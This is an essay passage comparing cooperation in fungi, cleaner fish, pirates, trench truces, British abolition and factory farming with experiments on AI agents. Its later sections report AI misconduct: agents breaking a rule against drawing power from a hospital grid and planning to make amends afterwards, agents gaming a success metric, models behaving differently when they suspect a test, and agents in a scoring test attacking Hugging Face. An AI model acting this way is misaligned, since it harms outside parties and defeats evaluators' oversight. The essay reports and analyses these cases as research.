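Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi live in the roots of most land plants. They collect phosphorus from the soil and pass some of it to the plant, which supplies them with sugars and fats. Because one plant usually hosts several fungi, a fungus that took sugars and fats but delivered little phosphorus could outgrow those that delivered more. Biologists call such a fungus a cheater, though the term does not imply intent.

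Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, found that plants and their root fungi each send more resources to partners that supply more. According to MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi*, they first grew a relative of alfalfa with fungi that delivered different amounts of phosphorus, and traced more of the plant's carbon to the species that delivered the most. The plant might have favoured that species for some other reason, so the researchers then grew roots and fungi in separate compartments of a dish and varied their supplies. The same species received more carbon when it had phosphorus to deliver, and roots with plenty of sugar received more phosphorus than roots with little.

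Either party can therefore retaliate by sending less, even if no one else is watching. *Study reveals nature's marketplaces can parallel those of humans* (Dunn, 2011) quotes Toby Kiers as saying that in some partnerships the host plant "enslaves" its partner, whereas here the fungi also withheld nutrients from uncooperative plants.

In *Plant preferential allocation and fungal reward decline with soil phosphorus* (2016), Ji and Bever measured what happens when a plant needs its fungal partner less. They divided the roots of each of 40 wild onions between two pots containing different fungi, only one of which helped onions grow. They used radioactive tracers to measure how much carbon the plants gave each fungus and how much phosphorus they got back. To make the plants less dependent on the fungi, they added fertiliser that raised the soil's phosphorus to as much as four times its natural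 level.

| Phosphorus in the soil | Phosphorus delivered by the better fungus, relative to the other | Carbon sent to the better fungus, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Natural level | 16.1 times | 3.6 times |
| Twice that | 11.5 times | 2.75 times |
| Three times | 5.3 times | No significant difference |
| Four times | 5.5 times | No significant difference |

At every level, the better fungus delivered nearly five times as much phosphorus per unit of carbon, but the onions no longer clearly favoured it in rich soil. With only ten onions at each level, Ji and Bever could have missed a small preference. But the share of the plant's carbon that went to the roots with the better fungus also fell, from 35% to 10%. Ji and Bever expect less helpful fungi to spread in heavily fertilised fields.

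How a plant directs its carbon is less certain. Weber, Bascompte and colleagues (2024), in *Plant choice between arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal species results in increased plant P*, tested 24 combinations of plants and fungi. Fungi that delivered more phosphorus received more carbon overall, but the evidence that individual plants favoured the better of their two fungi was equivocal. Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026), in *From invitation to eviction*, review the field and conclude that nobody has adequately shown that plants assess individual points of contact with a fungus. They would call a plant's treatment of a less helpful fungus punishment only if it made the fungus grow or reproduce less.

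A root might simply send more sugar wherever phosphorus makes it grow. This would still be structural pressure, because fungi that supply more phosphorus would get more sugar and leave more descendants. But the pressure doesn't make every species cooperate. MykoWeb describes plants that take both minerals and carbon from these fungi and give nothing back, a trait that has evolved several times.

### Cleaner fish

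The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. It prefers to eat their mucus, and it cheats by biting them to get it. *Arginine Vasotocin Regulation of Interspecific Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaner Fish* explains that researchers measure cheating by how often clients jolt. It also reports that rabbitfish of one species visit cleaners 144 times a day on average, so a cleaner could lose many future visits by cheating.

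Clients retaliate in different ways. Earlier fieldwork by Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that cleaners cheated other clients more often than predators, which could eat them. Harmless clients that lived nearby chased a cleaner that bit them, while those that ranged more widely could go to another cleaner.

Waiting clients also affect a cleaner's conduct. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* that these bystanders generally make cleaners more cooperative if the cleaners come from reefs with many fish of many species. Researchers can reproduce this in an aquarium with plastic plates in place of clients. In the version described in *Sex differences in the cognitive abilities of a sex-changing fish species*, each plate holds fish flakes and prawn, and cleaners prefer the prawn. The experimenters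 leave the plates in the water while the cleaner eats flakes but remove them if it eats prawn. Since the plates are not animals, sympathy for the client can't explain why a cleaner leaves the prawn alone.

Some cleaner fish use their good reputation to cheat. Binning and colleagues describe cleaners that stroke small local clients with their fins, which attracts other fish, and then bite the newcomers. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man similarly exploits a reputation for justice. Injections of the hormone cortisol can produce the same pattern in cleaners, so the behavior may not require much planning.

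*To clean or not to clean* reports that the cleaning partnership broke down in a tidal lagoon where the wrasse also pecked at coral. The coral may have given them another source of food, and so less reason to please clients, but the link between pecking and cheating was statistically weak.

### Pirate crews

Pirates in the early eighteenth century couldn't ask a court to enforce their agreements, and each knew that his shipmates were willing to rob people. Leeson (2007) argues in *An-arrgh-chy* that they kept order through democratic constitutions and checks on the captain's power. Crews elected their captains and could depose them. The captain had full command only in battle, while an elected quartermaster handed out food, loot and punishments.

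Pirate crews wrote down their rules before a voyage. The articles of Bartholomew Roberts's crew gave the captain two shares of any prize and an ordinary sailor one. They promised 800 dollars to a man who lost a limb. Anyone who stole from the company risked being left on a deserted shore. Written rules helped a crew agree on what counted as an abuse, so they could act together against it. According to *An-arrgh-chy! What Blackbeard can teach us about politics* (2008), a court that tried some pirates called them "wickedly united, articled together".

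Everyone on board was armed and lived for months within sight of everyone else, so cheating would have been hard to hide and dangerous if discovered. The same article reports Leeson's observation that modern pirates, who mostly work from land and make shorter commitments, no longer need such organisation. That fits a structural explanation, although modern pirates differ from Roberts's crew in many other ways.

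Because the payments for lost limbs also gave men less reason to hang back in a fight, the way pirates treated some of their captives is better evidence of moral motivation. In 1719 pirates off Sierra Leone captured the English captain William Snelgrave and were about to kill him when his own sailors begged for his life, saying that they had never served under a better man. The pirates spared him. Crews often asked captured sailors how their captain had treated them, and punished the cruel ones. They may have hoped to recruit the sailors, but many pirates had served under brutal captains themselves and probably meant what they said about justice. They did not extend this concern to the slaves Snelgrave was there to buy, and did not ask them about him.

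### Truces between the trenches

Opposing soldiers in the First World War had orders to kill each other, but on quiet stretches of the Western Front they often tried not to. In *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), the sociologist Tony Ashworth drew on diaries, letters and memoirs to describe what soldiers called "live and let live". He estimated that it occurred on about a third of British tours of duty in the trenches. Men let food reach the enemy, and gunners shelled the same spot at the same time each day so that everyone could take cover.

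In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod drew on Ashworth's history for an example of reciprocity between enemies. Units faced each other for weeks at a time and could retaliate quickly. Snipers fired at a wall until they made a hole in it, to show what they could do to a man. If one side broke the truce, the other might send back two or three shells for each one it received.

The generals watching from a distance wanted a war of attrition, but they couldn't easily tell harmless shelling from shelling meant to kill. To them, the truce was something like a price-fixing agreement between Ruth and a rival miller, since the two sides spared each other in a way that harmed a third party. The soldiers' restraint therefore doesn't show that they would have protected an outsider.

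Commanders eventually ordered raids on enemy trenches and expected prisoners or bodies as proof, so soldiers couldn't fake the raids. The raids killed men, the other side took revenge, and the truces broke down. Soldiers on both sides are unlikely to have lost their good nature just as the orders arrived, so their breakdown is fairly strong evidence that the truces depended on the situation. But the war was also becoming more destructive, and men who had lost friends in the great battles had more reason to hate the enemy.

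Some fellow-feeling did grow between the two sides. At Christmas in 1914, men from both sides met between the trenches, exchanged gifts and buried their dead. A British officer recalled that after shells had landed on his battalion during a friendly spell, a German climbed up in full view to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. He may have wanted to prevent retaliation, but he could have shouted his apology from below the parapet. Axelrod thought that repeated exchanges had given the soldiers some real concern for each other. If so, that concern was too weak to stop the raids once headquarters could check whether they had taken place.

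The statistician Andrew Gelman questions whether these soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. A man who raises his head to shoot may be shot, and killing one enemy hardly improves his chances of survival. If keeping his head down was the safest choice even in a single encounter, he gave up nothing by sparing the enemy, so he wasn't cooperating. Axelrod had assumed that weakening the enemy would help if a major battle came, which is more plausible for a battalion over several months than for one soldier on a single morning.

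### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

The Africans held on Spanish or Brazilian slave ships could neither reward Britain for helping them nor punish it for refusing. Yet after Parliament banned British slave trading in 1807, British governments spent 60 years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. They paid Spain £400,000 as part of a treaty against the trade, kept warships off West Africa and, in 1850, sent the navy into Brazilian ports.

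Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that about 5,000 British people died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and that it cost nearly 2% of national income a year. For comparison, the United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and most give less. Much of the estimated cost consists of lost trade and higher sugar prices, so the estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened to the sugar colonies without the campaign. Parliament could not have known the total cost in 1807. But by 1850, MPs knew that the campaign was expensive. When some of them proposed withdrawing the warships from West Africa that year, the House of Commons voted to continue the campaign.

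Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's campaign against the slave trade to religious reformers who thought the trade was a national sin. They call the reformers' motives parochial because the reformers wanted to cleanse their own society more than to help Africans as equals. The reformers had few votes in Parliament, but governments with narrow majorities needed them. A minister who backed the campaign to stay in office was therefore under structural pressure from people with moral motives. The reformers' own motives were mixed, since some warned that God would punish the nation, and wanting to avoid punishment is a prudential motive.

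Few people in Britain had seen the inside of a slave ship, but in 1788 campaigners began to publish a diagram of the *Brookes*, which showed hundreds of people packed side by side below deck. In 1792 several hundred thousand people signed petitions against the slave trade.

Historians have also proposed explanations based on self-interest. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined and industrialists came to prefer free trade. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Another suggestion is that once Britain had stopped its own traders, it wanted to stop foreign ones from supplying rival plantations. This may explain some of the support for patrols, but not the original ban. It also fits poorly with a campaign that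 cost as much as Kaufmann and Pape estimate.

Self-interest still limited what Britain did against slavery. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to compensate slave owners, who had friends in Parliament. The people they had enslaved got nothing. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the duties that had kept out slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, and British shoppers bought that sugar for years while the navy was still intercepting slave ships.

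Other governments had different reasons to end the slave trade. Brazil acted against it in 1850, with British warships on its coast. Forethought cites British pressure on slave-trading countries as an example of states conforming to each other's moral demands. Britain's moral motivation had become structural pressure on other countries, much as students who paid to punish free riders made contributing worthwhile for everyone else.

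### Farmed animals

Farmed animals are much less capable than people and can't bargain, vote or make people feel their resentment. They are the largest group of excluded parties whose treatment we can observe. Forethought says that over 70 billion land animals died in factory farms in 2025, and that there were no such farms in 1900. It also says that about 200 million chickens are killed each day, which would be 73 billion a year. These numbers don't include fish.

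A farmer under structural pressure can still treat his hens well where that means more eggs. He gains by preventing diseases that kill them, but may lose by giving each one more room. If one farm earns £12 by keeping 12 hens in a space and another earns £10 by keeping 8 in the same space, the first can undercut the second even though its hens are worse off. A kind farmer who gives his hens more room anyway may go out of business, which leaves more of the market to farmers who crowd theirs.

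Welfare laws are evidence that people care about animals even though animals can't repay them. The European Union banned the most restrictive cages for laying hens from 2012. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters supported minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves, including animals raised in other states for sale in California. The ballot was secret, so voters had no reputation to protect. Some may have been thinking about food safety, but that is unlikely to explain the whole majority.

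But a vote doesn't show how much people care. Suppose a law would add $50 a year to a household's food bill, and one vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the result. Voting for the law then costs the household an expected 0.005 cents a year. Someone who cares only very slightly about the animals can vote for the law and still buy the cheapest eggs. What people buy is better evidence of how much they will give up, though shoppers may not know how a farm treats its animals.

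Animal welfare laws suggest that people have some moral concern for animals, but not enough to give up much cheap meat. The US government does not apply its main humane slaughter law to poultry, although most of the land animals killed for food there are chickens. Most welfare laws restrict how farmers keep or kill animals but still allow both.

Animals may do better when outsiders can see what happens to them. In 2008 an undercover video showed workers at a Californian slaughterhouse abusing cows too weak to stand. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, and the government later tightened its rules on such cattle. Fear of disease played a large part in these responses, because cows that can't stand are more likely to be ill. Several American states have since restricted undercover filming on farms, which suggests that farmers expect to lose money if customers see more.

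### What the records leave out

Researchers chose most of these cases because they already knew the outcomes. Britain's campaign is famous because it was so expensive. It shows that a state can make large sacrifices for people who can't repay it. It doesn't show how often states do, because nobody writes comparable histories of the many governments that might have done something similar but didn't.

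The same problem affects judgements about what made cooperation work. Suppose 100 pirate crews all signed articles, 90 fell apart within a month, and the other 10 became famous. A historian who studied only the famous crews would find that all 10 had articles, but would miss that the 90 failed crews had them too. Partnerships between species present the same difficulty, because those that broke down long ago may have left no living examples.

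Successful cooperation sometimes leaves fewer records. Soldiers who made truces in the trenches had good reason to keep them out of official reports, and Ashworth relied partly on what veterans chose to remember. Researchers can no longer observe those trenches, but they can watch a cleaner fish for as long as they like, even if it never bites and so causes no jolts for them to count.

Even good records of what people said can hide their motives. In 1806, Britain's abolitionists promoted a ban on supplying slaves to enemy and foreign colonies as a way to hurt France and its allies. They avoided humanitarian arguments because they thought an appeal to national interest would win more votes. The ban passed and ended a large part of the British slave trade. A historian who relied on their speeches would have wrongly concluded that national interest was their motive.

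## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

Researchers can run a game between AI agents hundreds of times, varying the agents' rewards, memory, instructions or partners one at a time. Historians can't do this with events such as the trench raids of the First World War. Researchers can also give AI agents a game that people have already played. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) did this with language models, using the payoffs and networks of neighbours from a human experiment on the prisoner's dilemma.

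It's hard to learn why agents cooperate by studying language models. The models learn from human writing, including moral advice and textbooks on game theory, and may only be imitating it when they cooperate. It's also unclear what a model has at stake, since its payoffs are usually just numbers in its instructions, whereas experimenters pay human subjects real money.

Many experiments also pair a model with copies of itself. Copies share weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so they might cooperate for the same reason as Ruth and her exact copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate.

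A model may behave well because it suspects a test, or cheat because it recognises that it is in a game where nobody gets hurt. Either way, its conduct would be a poor guide to what it would do when the stakes were real.

### Learning without a moral reward

Agents that learn only from playing games avoid the first of these problems, because they have never read moral advice. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds and rewarded each network only for its own payoff. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs that chose their moves at random, with probabilities that depended on the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they had.

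The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when the researchers removed the simple programs from training, and also when the researchers kept the programs but told each agent at the start what kind of partner it faced.

Weis and colleagues explain this by training agents in stages. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its partner's strategy and find the best response during a game. The researchers then stopped that agent from learning between games and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, getting it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the payoffs. But when two extortioners played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training made both more cooperative. Agents that knew their partner's type from the start didn't need to adapt during a game, so they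 couldn't pressure each other this way.

This result is good evidence that structure can produce cooperation without moral motivation. It also shows how much the terms of cooperation depend on the partner's power, since the agent that could adapt within a game but couldn't learn across games got a worse deal than agents that could do both.

The cooperation may also have depended on the agents' limitations. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so perfect planners would have used backward induction and defected throughout. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because networks this small would treat the game much as if it had no end, but more capable agents might not treat it that way.

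### Learning to predict a partner

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies language-model agents that learn about each other during a repeated game. His theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that each agent learns to predict how play will continue, which it can do if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and never rules out anything that happens. The second is that each agent's plan eventually becomes close to the best response to its predictions.

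Under these assumptions, play almost certainly settles close to an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game, in which no agent could gain more than a tiny amount if it alone changed strategy.

In one version, each agent responds to a single guess about its partner's strategy instead of weighing every possibility at once. It picks the guess at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each strategy is, and responds to it as well as it can. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that Hal follows grim trigger and thinks there is a 10% chance that he always cheats. Kang proves that acting on one guess lowers her payoff by at most a certain fraction of the range of possible payoffs. That fraction is the chance that two such guesses would differ, which here is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1², or 18%. Once she is 99% sure, it falls to about 2%.

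This version also assumes that the partner's true strategy is on a short list that the agent considers, which may be unrealistic for agents that can do almost anything. Like the folk theorem, Kang's theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, so they may end up always cheating each other.

Kang's experiments show the same gap. He had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small language model, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5. They played 200 rounds, after which each further round had a 75% chance of happening. With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 40%. The stricter threshold from the section on repeated dealings is 70%, so the game favoured cooperation on both tests.

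Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. Some agents answered directly, some predicted the partner's next move and responded to it, and others guessed the partner's whole strategy and simulated how several long-term plans would do against it. With all three methods, the pairs were always playing something consistent with an equilibrium by rounds 190 to 200, though mutual defection counted as a success.

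He then described a cooperative strategy in the agents' instructions and told them to expect their partner to follow it. In another experiment, the agents also had to learn the payoffs from noisy results. The table shows the share of late rounds in which both agents followed the cooperative path, averaged over 20 games.

| How the agents chose | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 0% | 0% |
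| Predicted the next move | 0% | 15% |
| Compared long-term plans | 99.5% | 72.7% |

Agents that considered the future consequences of their choices cooperated, and the others mostly didn't. The successful agents compared plans only by their own payoffs, so they didn't need moral motivation to cooperate. This supports the structural account, but Kang's instructions named the strategy, and a program around the model did part of the planning by simulating the results.

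Any moral habits Qwen had learned from human writing weren't enough to make it cooperate when it answered directly, even though it was told in its instructions that its partner would probably cooperate.

### Free-riding in a shared fund

Some language models cooperate without being told to. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents, all running the same model, play 15 rounds of a game much like the shared-fund experiment with students. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

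The agents also chose between two groups each round. In one, members could spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. The other group had no rewards or punishments. The agents could see what others had done, but their names changed every round and they couldn't send messages. The instructions didn't include a goal.

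The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They took the figures for humans from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | Near 0% in the final rounds |
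| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The four ordinary models, listed first after the people, all contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation and may undermine it. The evidence that it may undermine cooperation is weaker than it looks, because the models differ in their training as well as in how much they reason, and all the reasoning models come from OpenAI. The fairest comparison is between the three settings of o3-mini, where average contributions rose with reasoning effort. But the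 high setting also had the most free riders, and the researchers could afford only one run of it.

The agents' stated reasons don't settle what motivated them either. One o1-mini agent correctly explained that, without sanctions, it could maximise its own payoff by contributing nothing. A Llama agent gave all 20 of its tokens and said this was partly to raise its own payoff. In a group of seven, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor, so giving 20 loses about 15. The Llama agent would need more than 15 reward tokens from the others to come out ahead. It may have been generous, been mistaken about its interests, or expected the others to reward it that much.

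To enforce cooperation, every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people used punishments more. The models' preference could be kindness or a habit of agreeable behaviour learned in training.

The main conditions differed in the model used, and the agents themselves decided whether to face sanctions. The experiment therefore shows that models vary widely under the same incentives, but not how much of Llama's cooperation would remain if the incentives changed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's parameters for Llama and o1-mini and found much the same patterns, which is weak evidence that these two models were not simply responding to payoffs. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are of little use for judging current ones.

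### Paying to protect a partner

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) changed the incentives directly and used much newer models. In his game, each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which, and to do so the partner has to pay and give up a small reward of its own.

Suppose Ruth can earn 0.35 by serving her own customers, or spend 0.10 on checking whether Hal's grain is mouldy. If she checks, the two of them gain 1 in total before costs, and Ruth gets a fixed share of it. Checking costs her 0.45, including the earnings she gives up, so a selfish Ruth checks only if her share is above 45%. If her share is 40%, she loses 0.05 by checking, although the pair gains 0.55 after costs. If the price of checking changes, a selfish Ruth needs a share above 0.35 plus the new price.

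Malenfant tested this with scripted partners, so only the agent's share and the price varied. Each model made 3,015 decisions. Three of the models switched close to the selfish threshold.

| Model | Checked when it would lose 0.05 | Checked when it would break even | Checked when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |

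Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the structural account predicts for selfish agents. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 98% of the cases where checking would leave it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and said that keeping the other agent from making an unsafe choice was more important. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments for something like moral motivation, because the agent accepted a loss for a benefit that went mostly to its partner.

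Opus is harder to interpret. It checked in 46% of all the cases where checking meant a loss, but in only 15% of those where the loss was just 0.05, so it must have helped more often when it had more to lose. A selfish agent wouldn't do that, and it would be strange for a generous one.

Malenfant also let pairs of agents play the whole game without a script, and here Fable 5 looked much less generous. It checked in 56% of cases when checking was free, 6% when the price was 0.15, and never when the price was 0.40. About half of its answers in the standard version of this game broke the required format, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. But they show that it is risky to infer a general motive from one kind of game.

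The unscripted game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the price of checking is between 0.15 and 0.30. At 0.20, for example, each agent gets 0.45 if both check and 0.35 if neither does. If only one checks, it loses 0.20 and its partner gets 0.50. At 0.30, the pair is no better off when both check than when neither does, and either agent could gain 0.15 by not checking while the other did. Yet Sol still checked 70% of the time at that price, and Opus 46%. At 0.40, these rates fell to 4% and 13%.

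Sol therefore seems selfish with a scripted partner but cooperative in the unscripted game. This may be because it pursues whatever objective the task appears to set. In the scripted test, Malenfant gave the agent a private payoff to maximise, whereas the main score in the unscripted game is an average for the whole group. An agent trying to raise that average would check until the price reached about 0.30, which is roughly when Sol stopped. If this is right, Sol cooperated because it had a shared goal, so the result favours neither account. Two copies of Sol might also have cooperated because each expected the other to make the same choice.

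Malenfant found a further reason not to judge cooperation by its results. He used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to Muse Spark 1.1, another recent model. The agents' joint success rose from 22% to 100%, but they almost stopped checking for each other. They had learned that the best-looking option was always unsafe, so they could avoid it without help. Their success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option unpredictable, and to zero when he made the worst-looking option the unsafe one.

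### Scarcity and moral instructions

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested whether agents would harm people outside the game, whereas the agents in Malenfant's game could help or neglect a partner. Four agents running the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each using 1 unit of power a turn. They could draw power from a shared battery, give each other power, or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The instructions forbade using the grid and said that doing so directly harmed humans and was a major ethical violation. But the people who depended on the grid were an excluded party, because they had no way to respond.

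The researchers varied how much power was available. When it was scarce, all four agents could survive if they shared the battery equally. When it was moderate or plentiful, they started with enough to survive without taking anything.

The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never used the grid, even when power was scarce. Qwen-2.5-72B used it about 20 times per game when power was plentiful and 31 times when it was scarce. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's use rose from 18 times to 21. Scarcity had a statistically significant effect on the behaviour of five models.

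The models that left the grid alone are evidence against a purely structural account, since the game had no penalty for using it and some of their agents ran out of power. We can't tell whether they cared about the people in the hospitals or were just obeying the instructions. An experimenter could find out by describing the harm without forbidding the action, or by forbidding an action that harmed nobody.

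Self-interest also doesn't fully explain why some models harmed people. Qwen took the grid's power even when supplies were plentiful and it didn't need that power to survive. Scarcity seems to have made an existing tendency worse. The agents were also bad at helping themselves. They almost never gave each other power, and at most half of the agents that avoided the grid survived, when equal sharing could have saved them all.

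Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to make the two worst offenders behave better. They added moral and emotional directives to the instructions in some games. In others, they sent the agent a message after each offence saying that it felt strong guilt and wanted to put things right. Some agents also kept a record of these messages. The researchers repeated these tests at each level of supply, so we can compare the effects of moral instructions and changed incentives. The table gives the share of turns in which agents used the forbidden grid.

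| Model and power supply | No moral instructions | Moral instructions | Guilt messages | Guilt messages and a record of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, plentiful | 37% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, scarce | 60% | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | 47% | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 69% | 16% | 16% | 11% |

Without moral instructions, making power plentiful reduced Gemini's use of the grid by 22 percentage points. Adding moral instructions when power was scarce reduced it by 53 points. For Qwen, the two changes had similar effects, of 23 and 20 points. But with the same moral instructions, Qwen's use of the grid rose from 3% of turns when power was plentiful to 40% when it was scarce. Some agents planned to break the rule first and make up for it later.

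These results favour a mixture of the two accounts. Moral instructions changed behaviour without changing the payoffs, and scarcity weakened their effect, at least on Qwen. But the researchers supplied the motives in words, as in the simulated hunter-gatherer society.

The guilt messages worked better for Qwen when power was scarce, and after receiving them some agents apologised or gave power to others. Mohammadi and Yavari say the agents discovered these ways of making amends without explicit instructions, but the agents had read in the messages that they had an impulse to rectify their mistake, which is a strong hint. The experiment shows that the agents acted differently after reading that they felt guilty, but it doesn't show that they felt guilt.

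### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored. The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can work together even when this harms a third party. But the agents all came from one developer and were taking part in the same test, so they may have cooperated because they had the same goal. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether agents with different goals would cooperate. We also can't assume that the other 500 or so held back for moral reasons, unless they knew about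 the attack, could have joined it and chose not to.
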